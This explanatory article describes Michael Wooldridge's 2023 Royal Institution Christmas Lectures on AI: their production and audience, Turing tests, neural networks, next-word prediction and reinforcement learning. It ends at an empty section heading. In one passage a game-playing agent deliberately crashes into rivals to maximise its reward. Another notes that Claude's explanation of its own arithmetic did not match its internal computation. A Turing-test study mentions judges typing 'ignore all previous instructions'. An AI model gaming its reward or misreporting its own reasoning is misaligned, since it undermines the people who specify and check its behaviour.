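# "The Truth about AI": Michael Wooldridge's 2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures

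## What were the 2023 Christmas Lectures, and how were they made?

"The Truth about AI" was a series of three lectures on artificial intelligence (AI) that Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist and professor at the University of Oxford, gave at the Royal Institution in London in December 2023. These were that year's Christmas Lectures, which the Royal Institution (Ri), a science charity founded in 1799, puts on every winter for young people. BBC Four showed them on 26, 27 and 28 December. According to the University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*, the first lecture, "How to Build an Intelligent Machine", covered how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. The second, "My AI Life", was about games and art, and the third, "The Future of AI: Dream or a Nightmare?", was about driverless cars and the risks of AI.

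### The Christmas Lectures

The lectures began in 1825, when children in Britain had little formal schooling. Each year a scientist, or occasionally two or three, explains a single subject with live demonstrations in the Ri's theatre. The lectures are aimed at 11 to 17 year olds, though plenty of adults watch. The BBC first televised them in 1936, with a 15-minute preview, and a series has aired every year since 1966. Other channels carried them from 2000 to 2009. They returned to the BBC in 2010, the year the Ri, then heavily in debt, cut each series from five lectures to three.

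John Millington, the Royal Institution's professor of mechanics, gave the first series of Christmas Lectures in December 1825, according to the Institution's *The origin of the CHRISTMAS LECTURES*. Most of the publicity in 2023 credited the physicist and chemist Michael Faraday with founding them. The Royal Institution's announcement, *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES*, did so, and its partners repeated the claim. Faraday gave his first series two years after Millington and eighteen more after that, which probably explains why he gets the credit. He may still have helped set the lectures up. The Royal Institution's *Impact report 2023-24* says he "instigated" them, which is compatible with Millington having lectured first.

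Wooldridge's 2023 series was the first set of Christmas Lectures devoted entirely to AI, but earlier series had covered the subject. Noa Leach (2023) overstated this in *Under the Hood of Artificial Intelligence*, a preview for the magazine BBC Science Focus, by describing Wooldridge's as the Ri's first Christmas Lecture on AI. In 2000, the engineer Kevin Warwick gave a series called "Rise of the Robots", which included a lecture titled "Things That Think". In 2008, the computer scientist Christopher Bishop gave "Hi-tech Trek", which, according to the Royal Institution's summary, covered the challenges of creating artificial intelligence. Its last lecture was called "Digital Intelligence".

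### The lecturer

Wooldridge had worked in AI for more than thirty years by then. The Royal Academy of Engineering counts him among the founders of research on multiagent systems, which studies what happens when several AI programs, perhaps with different owners and goals, have to cooperate, bargain or compete. An example is two programs trying to arrange a meeting for two busy people. The field relies largely on logic and game theory, so the technology behind ChatGPT was close to his speciality but outside it. According to the Royal Institution's *Meet the 2023 Lecturer*, he headed Oxford's computer science department from 2014 to 2021, was Director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute, and won the British Computer Society's Lovelace Medal in 2020. He had also written two introductions to AI for general readers, a Ladybird Expert book (2018) and *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020).

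His reasons for speaking in public go back to a phone call. In 2014 a large media outlet asked him to go on live television to discuss the risks of AI, and he declined, thinking they would find somebody better. "They didn't", he told the University of Oxford for a case study on public engagement. He then waited for some organisation to come out with a measured response to the alarm about AI, and none did. Books, festival talks and work for parliamentary inquiries followed. (Oxford's staff used AI to transcribe that interview and ChatGPT to draft the text, before a human editor finished it, so the exact wording of the quotations deserves a little caution.)

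### Why AI, and what the term covers

The Royal Institution approached Wooldridge in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. The Open University's *Watch this year's Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* put the number of ChatGPT users at around 100 million a month. The Royal Institution compared the moment to the arrival of the World Wide Web thirty years earlier. Tom Coveney, the BBC's commissioning head of science, gave a more practical reason: a new headline or television drama about AI appeared almost every day, and people without a doctorate in computing had trouble telling the science from the fiction.

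Artificial intelligence is the attempt to make computers do things that seem to take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a letter or recognising a face. The term covers many methods. In the older ones, programmers write out the rules. In machine learning, the program learns its task by adjusting itself in response to examples or feedback.

To filter junk mail, a programmer could write hundreds of rules, such as one that blocks any message containing the word "prize". With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or genuine. The program stores a number for each word, representing how strongly that word suggests junk, and adds up the numbers for the words in a message to guess whether it is junk. After a wrong guess, it adjusts those numbers slightly so that the total would be closer to the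 right answer next time. Training means repeating this over the whole collection, often many times. After training, the numbers usually stay fixed, and the filter uses them to classify new messages. Large modern systems have billions of such numbers and combine them in far more complicated ways than addition.

None of this was new in 2023. According to the Open University, Mike Richards, an academic there who advised on the series, attributed the recent surge to enormous volumes of data, very fast processors and machines that learn in ways modelled on human learning.

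### From the first approach to the filming

Wooldridge told BBC Science Focus, in *'Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?'*, that he was "flabbergasted" when the Ri contacted him and wondered whether it had the wrong person. He had watched the astronomer Carl Sagan give the lectures in the 1970s. He had never done serious television, and he told the University of Oxford, "I didn't want it to be the year that it went wrong".

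Before the scripts were finished, the Ri consulted students aged 16 to 18 at its annual Youth Summit. In 2023 it held two summits, in London and York, so that more students could come. Attendance was free, and each school could bring up to twenty students. The Royal Institution (2023) said the purpose was to gather young people's opinions, concerns and interests "to aid the writing" of the script. Sarah C and Dami O described the London summit, held on 18 September, in *Year 13 Royal institution Youth Summit on Artificial Intelligence*, written for their school's website. The day opened with a panel of experts that included Wooldridge, followed by talks on the ethics and philosophy of AI and a demonstration of AI in phones and smart watches. After lunch, the students debated in small groups. It is hard to judge how much of this reached the stage, because the Royal Institution's *Trustees'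 Report and Financial Statements* for the year to September 2024 says the lectures incorporated the students' "views and sentiments" but gives no example.

The demonstrations came largely from the Ri's demonstration team, the small group of staff who devise and build the props. Wooldridge had ideas of his own, but he told the University of Oxford that the team had come up with "a ton of really good demos" by themselves. For a sense of scale, the team built 24 demonstrations for the following year's three lectures, according to the Royal Institution's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025. The team also told Wooldridge that, by tradition, every series should have an explosion and a dog.

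He worked on outlines and scripts for the rest of the year, and more or less full time in the final fortnight. He recalled that when he said he would be happier once the script was settled, everybody laughed and told him "we will still be changing it on the day". The team held several rehearsals to work out the choreography, since guests, props and cameras had to share a small floor. They could not rehearse everything, because many demonstrations relied on a volunteer of about twelve whom Wooldridge had never met. He also could not predict the result of the live Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers.

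Filming took place on the evenings of 12, 14 and 16 December 2023. The Cambridge Museum of Technology (2023) listed all three dates when it sold tickets for a live relay. The Royal Institution's *CHRISTMAS LECTURES 2023 screening room* confirms the first two, and the University of Manchester's *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures LIVE! @ Jodrell Bank* (2023) confirms the third. Manchester's listing allowed two and a half hours for the last recording and warned of breaks in filming, so relay audiences saw something slower and rougher than the broadcast. The theatre was full each night, with 200 free tickets for schools, and the Ri streamed the filming to 25 other venues around the UK, its highest number so far.

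### Who did what

The Ri hosted the lectures and produced them with Windfall Films, a London television company. Windfall Films credits Zara Powell as series producer, David Dugan as executive producer and David Coleman as director. The BBC commissioned and broadcast the programmes. The Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, was a co-producer for the first time and supplied Richards as academic consultant.

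Two outside supporters also provided money. CGI, an IT and business consulting firm, was title partner for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 series. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds much of the country's science, supported the lectures for the sixth year running. The Royal Institution itself spent about £0.3 million on the Christmas Lectures in 2023–24, out of a total of £6.6 million, according to its impact report.

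### What Wooldridge hoped to do

Before the broadcast, Wooldridge described his aims several times, with varying emphasis. He told BBC Science Focus that this was the first generation to grow up with tools like ChatGPT, and that he wanted them to go in "with their eyes open", excited about the possibilities and aware of the risks. In the same interview, he said he hoped to show "that there's nothing to be afraid of with AI". In the Royal Institution's announcement, however, he said that AI "does not come without risk" and that advances could create losers as well as winners.

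The reassuring line fits awkwardly with the other two. He probably meant the fear that comes from not knowing what is inside the machine, since he had just been talking about showing people what goes on under the bonnet. The third lecture covered the actual dangers.

### Broadcast and schools

The first programme went out at 8pm on Tuesday 26 December. All three were also on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, and the Ri put them on its YouTube channel for viewers abroad as soon as they had aired.

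The Royal Institution pointed teachers to a collection of activity sheets and videos on AI. It also gave away just under 800 kits for a classroom debate on the question "Will the benefits of AI outweigh its risks?", down from 1,200 kits on DNA evidence the year before.

Pupils could also question researchers directly. From 8 January to 9 February 2024, the Ri paid for an "AI Zone" on I'm a Scientist, a website where school classes hold live text chats with scientists. I'm a Scientist's *AI Zone Report January 2024* (2024) counted 36 scientists and 714 students from 23 schools. Schools booked 52 chats, of which 40 went ahead. Of the active students, 79% came from schools that the organisers give priority, for instance because they serve poorer areas. Some questions were about careers or sport, but others were about AI itself. One student asked what happens to all the information people feed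 into ChatGPT. Another asked how an AI could be biased when it has no personality, and a scientist answered that it replicates the biases people give it.

### Audience and reception

The programmes drew an audience of just over 1.6 million on BBC Four and iPlayer in the first 30 days. That made them the channel's second most-watched factual series of the year. Even so, the Royal Institution told its members that the figure was "significantly lower" than the previous year's and "a disappointing outcome" for so topical a subject. It offered no explanation. The neighbouring years, all on the Ri's figures, show the size of the dip:

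| Series | Lecturer and subject | Audience in first 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Jonathan Van-Tam, Covid-19 | about 3.2 million |
| 2022 | Sue Black, forensic science | 2.9 million |
| 2023 | Michael Wooldridge, AI | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | Chris van Tulleken, food | 3.2 million |

These totals count views, not individual viewers. The Ri's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) splits the 2022 figure into 1.2 million views for the first lecture, 0.9 million for the second and 0.8 million for the third, so anyone who watched all three is counted three times. If the 2023 total works the same way, as the Ri's direct comparison suggests, the AI lectures averaged a little over half a million views each. The "3 million views a year" mentioned in publicity for the series was the Ri's figure for the Christmas Lectures in general, and this series reached about half of it. None of these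 figures includes YouTube views.

There seem to be no press reviews. AIhub's *The Truth about AI* (2024), a notice on a website about AI research, describes the lectures but does not evaluate them. Wooldridge said he received kind words from colleagues, students and strangers, and that people on social media had fun with a 1980s film reference he had slipped in. The Royal Institution printed one comment from a BBC Four viewer, who had watched with children and found it "so well explained".

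There is even less evidence of what anyone learned. The Ri surveyed its theatre audience after the 2022 series, and its report *Our impact 2022-23* said that 97% of the 11- to 17-year-olds felt they understood forensic science better. That is a weak test because it records how children felt after an exciting evening and leaves out everyone who watched at home. The Ri's annual and impact reports give no such figure for the AI lectures.

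## How did the first lecture explain neural networks and ChatGPT?

"How to Build an Intelligent Machine" lasted 59 minutes and explained machine learning by comparing it with the brain. According to Learning on Screen's *The Royal Institution Xmas Lectures 2023* (2023), a catalogue record of the broadcast, Wooldridge asked what artificial intelligence is and introduced Alan Turing's test for machines. He then covered real and artificial neurons, drones that learned to fly through structures in the theatre, and ChatGPT. He ended by discussing whether AI might one day help people understand animals.

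The closest thing to a full text of Wooldridge's explanation is a transcript of another talk, which he gave to adults at the Ri on 6 December 2023, six days before filming began. The transcript is on VoiceTube, a website for language learners, and the Royal Institution's recording is titled *What's the future for generative AI?* (2023). He covered neural networks and ChatGPT in both the talk and the lecture, but he may have told the adults some things that he didn't tell the children.

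The credits in the Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 1/3* thank several guests, including Sarah de Lagarde, Steve Mould, Safa Abbas, Justin Grayston of Google and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of Cohere, a company that builds language models. They don't describe what the guests did. The University of Oxford says only that Mould was one of the Oxford colleagues, students and alumni who joined Wooldridge during the series.

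### Ai-Da and the imitation game

The lecture opened with Ai-Da, a humanoid robot with cameras in its eyes, painting Wooldridge's portrait. Software turns the camera image into brush strokes, and a mechanical arm paints them. The robot also held a conversation with Wooldridge, according to Ai-Da Robot's *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*. Family Tree's *Ai-Da Robot to feature in Royal Institution Christmas lectures* (2023) announced on the eve of filming a plan to reveal the painting at the end. The opening was slightly odd because Wooldridge had just told BBC Science Focus that AI should never be presented as if it were human.

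Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, proposed his imitation game in 1950 to replace the vague question of whether machines can think. In the first version, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman, and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick out the human.

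The audience played a version of the Turing test in the theatre. Wooldridge had said beforehand that programs able to pass had existed for only a couple of years. The Royal Institution called it a "high stakes" test but left the result out of its summaries. One game would have proved little, because a judge who guesses at random picks the human half the time.

Turing may never have meant for anyone to run the test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the test was a device within a larger philosophical argument, and that early AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky understood it that way. Practical contests began only in the early 1990s.

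### Turing tests since 2023

The largest test was an online game in 2023. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and then guessed which it was. *Who are you?* (2026), a review of the field, reports that they were right in 68% of games overall but only 60% of games against a machine. It also reports an early test of GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time of the lectures. With the best set of instructions, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its conversations, while real people passed in 66% of theirs.

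In both of those tests the judge met one partner at a time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the three-person version, which is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. Each judge held two text conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the human. Some models received only basic instructions, while others were told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by simple rules, for comparison. They ran 1,023 games in all, and the table gives the share in which the judge took the machine for the human.

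| Machine | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing the character | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% |

A score near 50% means that judges could not tell the machine from the person. GPT-4.5 scored higher, as judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Most judges made small talk, and only about one in eight games included questions of knowledge or reasoning. The few judges who said something bizarre, or typed "ignore all previous instructions", were the most accurate. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and is at best indirect evidence of intelligence. The character they wrote for the model supports that conclusion,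 since it was partly meant to hide how much the model knew.

Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and got the opposite result. Only one participant mistook the model for a person, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. Temtsin suspects that models passed in other studies because the games were short. That may be partly true, but Temtsin tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from that of a weaker model.

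Newer models need less help to pass as human. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test for *Cultural Competence in Context* in Finnish, a language with far less text to learn from than English. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail. They also had it write its own instructions, so that any success could not be credited to a researcher's skill. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many judges took casual spoken Finnish as a sign of a human, but only two of the 23 judgements that cited it were correct. Thirty-six games is a small sample, though, and judges with a modest ability to spot the machine could have produced the same score.

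Speech was still harder to fake early in 2026. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversations, and people judged 73% of the recordings correctly overall, and 84% of those in which one speaker was a machine.

### Living neurons and a network of liquid

After Turing's game, the lecture turned to the brain. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when they are strong enough, sends out an electrical pulse. The audience watched living neurons fire under a microscope. bit.bio, a company near Cambridge that makes cells for research, supplied them, and a laboratory at King's College London grew them for 12 days before a taxi took them across the river (bit.bio, *Culturing neurons in time for the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*, 2023). Arjuna Nagendran, a consultant at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery, also appeared in the lecture. UCLH (2023),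 the trust that runs his hospital, says he helped brainstorm ideas for the series but does not describe what he did on stage.

The lecture used liquid to model an artificial neural network. According to AIhub, the liquid filled containers until it activated a "neuron", and the setup represented a simple network that sorts things into classes.

The arithmetic behind this is short. An artificial neuron receives several numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on. It multiplies each by a weight, which represents how much that input counts, and adds up the results. A simple neuron with three inputs switches on if the total reaches a threshold t:

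w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ ≥ t

In the adult lecture, Wooldridge described a neuron that switches on when most of its inputs are red. With three inputs, the neuron would have weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.

Suppose instead that the neuron has to recognise fire engines (the numbers here are invented). Its three inputs record whether a vehicle is red, whether it is large and whether it carries a ladder, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights again start at 1 and the threshold at 2. A large red fire engine with a ladder scores 3, so the neuron correctly switches on. But it also switches on for a London bus, which scores 2 because it is red and large.

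Training corrects this by changing the weights. One simple rule is to subtract 0.25 from the weight of every input that was on during a false alarm, and to add 0.25 after a miss. After the false alarm on the bus, the weights for "red" and "large" drop to 0.75. A bus now scores 1.5 and the neuron stays off, while the red fire engine scores 2.5 and still turns it on. A yellow fire engine scores 1.75, a miss, so the weights for "large" and "ladder" rise to 1 and 1.25. The yellow engine now scores 2.25, and a bus, at 1.75, stays below the threshold.

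A big white lorry with a ladder on top would also count as a fire engine. No choice of weights can prevent this, because the lorry produces the same three inputs as the yellow engine. Adding more inputs or neurons would fix this.

Large networks arrange their neurons in layers, each feeding the next. This makes training harder, because the examples give the right final answer but not the right output for neurons in the middle layers. The computer works backwards from the error. It calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The neurons usually have graded outputs instead of just on or off, because an output that jumps between the two doesn't show the effect of a small change in a weight. Wooldridge told his adult audience only that training means adjusting the network. He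 said the mathematics was not very hard, but that you need an awful lot of it.

Liquid is a good way to show inputs adding up to a threshold. The flow from each source represents a weighted input, and a container filling to the right level represents a neuron switching on. Much else about a real network is hard to show with liquid. Many weights are negative, so one input can count against another, but pouring liquid in can only raise the level. A container that feeds two others has to divide its contents between them, whereas a computer can send the same number to a thousand neurons. Containers also don't adjust themselves after a mistake, as a network must do to learn.

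The comparison with living cells is looser still. bit.bio went too far when it wrote that machine learning models are based on the natural workings of the human brain. The idea for neural networks did come from biology. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts noticed that networks of nerve cells resembled electrical circuits. But a living neuron sends pulses whose timing can matter, its connections work by chemistry, and nobody has shown that brains learn by the backwards calculation described above. Wooldridge pointed out another difference: he had not had to absorb 500 billion words to learn.

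He was less careful when he compared GPT-3's size with the brain's. He told the adults that GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, not far off the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Parameters are a network's adjustable numbers, and nearly all of them are weights on connections, so the fair comparison is with the brain's connections. He said each neuron has up to 8,000. Even at 1,000 each, the brain would have about 500 times as many connections as GPT-3 had parameters.

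### Drones in the theatre

According to the Royal Institution, the audience watched as the drones were trained to recognise structures in the theatre and fly through them without a pilot. The Ri has not published the details of the method. In a common arrangement, a neural network finds the opening in the camera's picture, and a control program steers the drone to keep that opening in the centre.

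The network can learn its part from labelled examples, which is called supervised learning. Wooldridge explained it to the adults with photographs of Turing. Each came with the words "Alan Turing", and training adjusted the network until the picture produced the name. For a drone, the examples would be pictures of the structures with the openings marked. (Machines can also learn by trial and error, which was a subject of the second lecture.)

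Networks trained this way often fail on things unlike their training examples. Wooldridge showed the adults a video from inside a Tesla, in which the car's display filled with what he took to be stop signs rushing towards the car. A lorry ahead was carrying a load of them. The car's training had presumably never included moving signs. He said that if people took one thing home from the evening, it should be that video.

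### How ChatGPT chooses a word

Wooldridge had promised games that would explain ChatGPT. He used his phone's autocomplete to explain it to the adults. When he types "I'm going to be" in a message to his wife, the phone suggests "late" or "in the pub", because he has usually typed those words next.

A large language model also starts from the text so far and gives every possible next word a probability. For "I'm going to be", the result might look like this, with invented figures:

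| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| late | 45% |
| in | 20% |
| home | 15% |
| there | 10% |
| anything else | 10% |

The program picks a word, usually with some randomness so that likelier words come up more often. It adds that word to the text and runs the whole calculation again. If it picks "in", the next step might give "the" a probability of 50%, and the step after that might give "pub" 30%. The chance of getting "in the pub" is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. A long essay comes out in the same way, one piece at a time. (The pieces are often parts of words.)

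To train the model, the computer hides the next word of a real text and compares the model's probabilities with the word the writer used. If the word was "late", the computer adjusts the weights so that the model would give "late" slightly more than 45% next time. Developers can use so much text because nobody has to label it, since the text already includes the correct next word.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion words. Wooldridge said that a person reading a thousand words an hour would need more than a thousand years to read them all, but the actual figure is about 57,000 years, even without sleep. The training took months on very expensive supercomputers, and he said that no university in Britain or America could build such a model from scratch. ChatGPT is a more polished descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on people's judgements of its answers.

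Wooldridge told the adults that a phone's autocomplete and ChatGPT do exactly the same thing and differ only in scale. Both do predict the next word, but their methods can differ. A simple autocomplete can count which words have followed which. Counting doesn't work for longer texts because almost every paragraph anyone types is new, so a language model has to calculate its prediction from the meaning and arrangement of words it hasn't seen in that order. GPT-3 could do this because of a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its main feature, attention, lets the network give more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the current prediction. Wooldridge mentioned the transformer but did not explain it.

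### Does a language model think?

In an interview published between the first two filmings, Wooldridge said that people imagine a mind on the other side of the screen, but "there absolutely is not". He told Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, that ChatGPT is "just a statistical algorithm". In the adult lecture he went further and said that no reasoning at all goes on inside these neural networks.

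Earlier in the same lecture, though, he had puzzled over something that fits badly with this. Someone had told GPT-3 that Tom was three inches taller than Dick, who in turn had two inches on Harry, and asked for the gap between Tom and Harry. It answered five inches. Nobody had trained it to solve such problems, and he asked where on earth the ability came from. It also made mistakes, such as agreeing that two siblings can each be taller than the other. (Several viewers of the recording pointed out that they can, at different ages.)

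The best reply so far comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, looked inside a version of Claude. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", internal activity representing Texas appeared, though the question had not mentioned Texas. When the researchers replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model was using an intermediate step to reach its answer, as a person might. In another experiment, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and activity for the rhyme word "rabbit" appeared before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the line ended in a different rhyme.

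This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no reasoning. "Statistical algorithm" describes how the model was trained, but doesn't specify what kind of calculation the training produced. The evidence is limited, because the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. It also revealed a reason for caution about models' descriptions of themselves. When Claude was asked how it had added two numbers, its answer described the school method of carrying the one, but its internal activity showed a different method.

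Wooldridge also said that a model does not pause to consider the best answer. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but since late 2024 companies have released "reasoning" models. These learn through rewards to write out long workings, try different approaches and correct their mistakes before they reply.

Wooldridge's case against consciousness in ChatGPT is stronger. He said that if you leave a conversation with it and go on holiday for two weeks, it does not get bored or wonder where you are, because no calculation takes place. This rules out a chatbot that is lonely while it waits for its user, but it doesn't settle whether the program experiences anything while it is running. Wooldridge admitted that nobody understands how consciousness arises in brains either.

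### Understanding animals

The lecture ended with the question of whether the same technology could help people understand other species. Tom Mustill, a biologist and film-maker, was a guest. According to the University of Oxford, he was working with Michael Bronstein, a professor there, on Project CETI, which studies how whales communicate.

Language models are attractive here because they learn the patterns of a language from examples, without a dictionary. In principle, a network could learn from recordings which whale sound tends to follow which. But even perfect prediction of the next click would not reveal what the clicks mean. People can check a chatbot's English because they already speak it, whereas researchers would have to match whale sounds to what the animals were doing at the time, then test their guesses, perhaps by playing a sound back and watching how the whales respond.

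## What did the second lecture show AI learning to do?

"My AI Life" covered games, then medicine, then art. The games introduced learning by trial and error. To train a network to label photographs, people have to supply the right answers. But in a game, often nobody knows the best move, so the program has to try moves and find out how well they work.

### Learning from rewards

A dog called Freya helped Wooldridge explain this, with Kaitlin of Encore Dogs, according to the Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 2/3*. The method is reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. The program takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and updates its estimate of how good that action is. Next time it usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries another in case that works better. A simple rule for the update is:

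new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the difference between the reward and the program's estimate of it. The ½ controls how fast that estimate changes, and real systems usually use a much smaller number.

Suppose a program controls a cartoon dog that can either sit or jump up when it hears "sit". The program keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, counting a biscuit as 1 and no biscuit as 0. Both estimates start at 0, and each time the dog acts, the estimate for that action moves halfway towards the reward it received. Three biscuits for sitting raise that estimate to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Then the owner runs out of biscuits, and the next sit lowers it to about 0.44. The dog still sits, because the estimate for jumping is 0. But if it happens to jump up and a visitor gives it a biscuit, the estimate for jumping rises to 0.5, which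 is higher than the estimate for sitting.

In chess, the reward for a good move may come forty moves later. The usual solution is to treat the estimate for the next position as part of the reward. If a move leads to a position that the program already rates at 0.9, the program adjusts its estimate for that move towards 0.9. Over many games, this raises the estimates for the earlier moves that lead to wins.

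The comparison with dog training holds for the basic mechanism. A trainer can't tell a dog what to do in words, so she rewards it when it gets something right. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found brain cells in monkeys whose activity resembled the gap in the brackets. The cells fired more when a reward was better than expected and less when an expected reward didn't come. Some programs also learn directly from a human trainer. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), Brad Knox introduced the first such system, TAMER, in 2008, and ChatGPT's training on people's judgements is a later example.

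But a dog wants the biscuit, whereas the program's reward is only a number in a formula. Dogs also need far fewer attempts, partly because they can watch the trainer's face and hands. A trainer can also use her judgement, for instance by withholding the biscuit if the dog sits somewhere it shouldn't. The program gets its reward whenever the formula's conditions are met, including in cases that its designers didn't think of.

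### A racing driver that crashed on purpose

This happened to Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that drives in the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo. Kaushik Subramanian, a Sony AI researcher who works on it, was a guest in the lecture. Wooldridge had told BBC Science Focus that he hoped to have children from the audience play with some of the world's most sophisticated game AI, and he probably had Sophy in mind. The Ri's summary doesn't give the result of any race.

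Sophy learned from its own driving, without copying human players, on a system that eventually had access to more than 1,000 PlayStation 4 consoles. Its reward combined progress around the track with avoiding collisions, steering smoothly and respecting racing etiquette. A week before its first public races, in July 2021, Sony AI found Sophy was crashing into opponents on purpose and blocking them aggressively. Testers at Polyphony Digital, which makes the game, said this would get it disqualified. The researchers changed the reward and trained new versions within the week.

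Etiquette is harder to put into a formula than speed. Human stewards watch replays and decide penalties according to the circumstances, so the researchers had no exact rules to copy. They also had no collection of past rulings to learn from. A driver that is too polite also loses, because it gives way whenever another car comes close.

Four of the world's best Gran Turismo players won the July event by 86 points to 70, although Sophy came first in two of the three races. In the October rematch, on the same tracks with the same cars, an improved Sophy took the top two places in every race and won by 104 to 52. The work made the cover of the journal Nature in February 2022. By the time of the lecture, Sophy was a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7.

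The 2021 contest was not quite even, because the game gave Sophy the exact shape of the track and the positions and speeds of the other cars, which a human has to work out from the screen. In 2025 the researchers built a version that had this extra information during training but raced using only a camera view and readings of its own car's motion. It consistently beat 19 opponents, even when it started at the back of the grid. On one track it did better than the original Sophy because it could see which way the other cars were facing.

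### Chess and Go

The lecture also covered chess and Go as training grounds for AI, with a contribution from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo. Computers reached the top level in chess first, without this kind of learning. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them largely by rules that people had written. This approach worked poorly for Go because a player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write good rules for scoring a position.

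AlphaGo learned to score positions instead. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning, so the program could search only the lines of play worth following. DeepMind first trained it on games between strong human players and then had it play against itself, with a reward for winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. The following year DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started from only the rules. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

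Go is unusually well suited to learning by trial and error because a computer can easily play millions of games, the rules are exact, and the winner is clear. Treating patients has none of these advantages. A hospital can't try millions of treatments to see which work, so medical AI relies mostly on labelled examples.

### Scans, tremors and tumours

Ana Namburete, a computer scientist at Oxford, had about four minutes of the lecture to show how AI can measure a baby's brain before birth. According to Pembroke College, Oxford's *Using AI to Revolutionise Medicine*, she and a volunteer from the audience used an artificial model of a pregnant woman's abdomen to produce an ultrasound video. Each frame showed one slice through the baby's brain. The person holding the probe moves and tilts it by hand, so the slices come out at many different angles. The AI predicts where each slice belongs and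 which way it faces, then assembles the slices into a three-dimensional picture.

Doctors also need something to compare a brain with to decide whether it is growing normally. Two months before the lecture, Namburete and colleagues had published an atlas of the developing brain, built from more than 2,500 three-dimensional scans. It gives an average brain for each week, starting at 14 weeks of pregnancy. According to the University of Oxford's *Policy brief*, this filled a six-week gap in what researchers knew. The atlas also showed that the two sides of the brain mature differently, for example in a region associated with language, where the difference peaked at 20 to 26 weeks.

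Pembroke said such images could help identify babies who may need extra support. That is plausible, but an accurate measurement helps a baby only if doctors can act on it. The Oxford OMNI Lab, Namburete's research group, says research centres around the world now use its software to measure brains in ultrasound scans. That is good evidence that other scientists find the tool useful, though it doesn't show that the tool improves babies' health.

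The part on Parkinson's disease involved Rory Cellan-Jones, formerly the BBC's main technology correspondent, who has the disease, and Rutger Zietsma, chief executive of Manus Neurodynamica. The company makes a pen for assessing fine hand movements, with tablet software to help doctors interpret the results. Zietsma presumably brought the pen along, though the Ri says only that the lecture covered the monitoring of Parkinson's. Par Equity, an investment firm, says that studies found the pen could help tell Parkinson's from other causes of shaking, such as essential tremor. Monitoring is a different task from diagnosis, because the pen would have to detect small changes in one person over months, even though symptoms can vary a lot within a day.

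The lecture also included AI for planning cancer treatment. Many of these tools are for radiotherapy, where a specialist has to outline the tumour and the healthy organs around it on scan after scan before treatment, so that the beam hits the tumour and avoids the organs. A network trained on scans outlined by specialists can produce a first draft in minutes, which the specialist then corrects. The time saved depends on how much needs correcting.

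Two guests' roles are unclear. Emily Grossman is a science communicator with a PhD in cancer research, so she might have helped with the part on cancer treatment. The Ri also thanks Martin Grady, without giving a job or organisation.

### The shape of a protein

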